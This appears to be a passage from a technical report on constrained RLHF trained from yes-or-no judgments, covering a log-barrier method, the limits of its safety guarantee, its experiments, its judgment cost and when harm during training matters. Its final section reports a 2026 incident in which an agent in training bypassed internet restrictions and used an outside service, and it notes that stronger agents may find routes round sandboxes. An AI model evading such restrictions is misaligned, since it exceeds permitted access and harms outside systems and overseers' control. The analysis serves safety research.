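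The method uses no reward or cost model and learns from yes-or-no judgments. It measures harmlessness, where higher is better, and the margin is the amount by which a policy's average harmlessness exceeds the required minimum $b$. With one limit, the learner maximises

$$V_r + \eta\,\log\big(V_g - b\big),$$

where $V_r$ is the average helpfulness, $V_g$ the average harmlessness and $\eta$ a small constant. The logarithm falls without limit as the margin approaches zero, much like the penalty Akametalu and colleagues used near the edge of the safe set. Its effect on each update is to give harmlessness a weight of $\eta$ divided by the margin. With $\eta = 0.05$, this weight is 0.1 at a margin of 0.5, 1 at 0.05 and 10 at 0.005. Unlike an ordinary multiplier, this weight rises before a violation.

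Each update has three parts.

1. The learner produces answers with the current policy, and evaluators judge whether each is harmless enough. From the share of positive judgments, the learner estimates the margin, then subtracts an allowance for error.
2. It changes the parameters slightly in many random directions and produces a second answer with each altered policy. Evaluators choose the more helpful and the more harmless answer of each pair. If 73% choose the new answer, the formula for comparisons above gives it a lead of 1. Averaging these leads over the random directions shows which changes improve each score.
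3. It takes a step small enough that, if the estimates are accurate, the margin shrinks by at most half.

Both answers in a pair use the same random numbers, so they are identical until the altered policy picks a different word. This removes much of the noise from the comparison.

The guarantee needs a known safe policy that meets every limit with room to spare, such as a model that has already learned from good examples. The learner must also know how evaluators' choices depend on the quality of the answers, and how sharply a change in the parameters can change the policy's behaviour. Finally, close to a limit there must always be some change that improves every score at risk. Under these assumptions, and with enough judgments per update,

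$$P\big(\text{every policy run in } T \text{ updates meets the limits}\big) \ge 1 - T\delta,$$

where $\delta$ is the probability that the estimates are inaccurate in a given update.

This bound guarantees nothing at the settings used in the experiments. In the test with a language model, $T = 300$ and $\delta = 0.1$, so $T\delta = 30$ and the bound is below zero. For 95% confidence over the whole run, $\delta$ must be about 0.00017, which would make the allowances for error roughly 60% larger. The experiments also estimate these allowances from the data instead of using the theorem's formulas. The results therefore show how the method behaves in practice but do not test the guarantee.

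The first experiment used an artificial problem with six states, three actions and three limits. The new method never exceeded a limit in 2,000 updates with ten random seeds. A multiplier method that learns from the same kind of judgments exceeded a limit in about two thirds of its updates, but it came much closer to the best permitted reward of 5.31, ending 0.08 short when the judgments had little noise. The new method started 1.44 short and ended 0.58 short.

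The second experiment used a real language model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, with only eight trainable parameters. Its 256 evaluators were simulated, and scores from Dai and colleagues' reward and cost models determined their answers.

| Method | Updates with a negative estimated margin | Smallest estimated margin | Helpfulness, last 100 updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | 0% | +0.025 | 2.74 |
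| Multiplier | 43.5% | −0.512 | 2.94 |
| No limit | 91.7% | −1.029 | 3.52 |

Helpfulness started at 2.39, so the cautious method made real progress. But the estimates have a standard error of about 0.05, and the smallest margin is only half that, so the policy with that margin may have been slightly over the limit.

Harmlessness scores ran from 0 to 5, and the limit again applied only to their average, which had to be at least 2.25.

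The method also needs an enormous number of judgments. At these settings, one run uses about 157 million. If people gave them at ten seconds each, they would need about 437,000 hours. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the theory puts the number of judgments needed to come within $\varepsilon$ of the best permitted policy at

$$\varepsilon^{-8} + d^5\,\varepsilon^{-7},$$

where $d$ is now the number of trainable parameters. Going from 8 parameters to 8,000, still very few for a language model, would multiply the second term by $10^{15}$.

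### When training can do harm

In the reinforcement learning stage of Safe RLHF, the reward and cost models score the answers and no person reads them, so a harmful answer affects nobody, just as nobody is hurt when a simulated robot falls over. People do read the answers during annotation, and Dai and colleagues describe measures to protect the annotators' mental health. Strictly limiting harmful answers at this stage would defeat part of the purpose of annotation, because the cost model needs examples of them to learn from. Dai and colleagues chose Alpaca-7B partly because it produced both harmful and harmless answers.

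The training period matters more when other people receive the output. Chen and colleagues point out that people may evaluate, inspect or even deploy a policy from the middle of training. If a company kept training a model on live conversations, its users would receive answers from every policy it tried.

Agents that can run code or use other tools may affect outside systems before anyone deploys them. In September 2026, OpenAI stopped a training run after an agent bypassed restrictions on live internet access and used an outside service, then paused other training of its most capable models, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) and IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). OpenAI said the reward signal in that run "already correctly penalised this behaviour".

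A penalty makes an action less likely in later episodes but cannot undo the effects the action has already had on outside systems. A limit on average cost is also a poor way to detect rare events. If one episode in 100,000 affects an outside system, and each such episode has a cost of 100, these episodes add only 0.001 to the average, far less than the sampling error in the example with 4,000 test prompts. A training run of a million episodes would still contain about ten of them.

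Like the quadrotor's safety controller, restrictions on what an agent can reach can protect outside systems starting with the first episode, even if the agent's policy is poor. But they must block every route the agent might find, and a stronger agent may find routes its designers did not consider.
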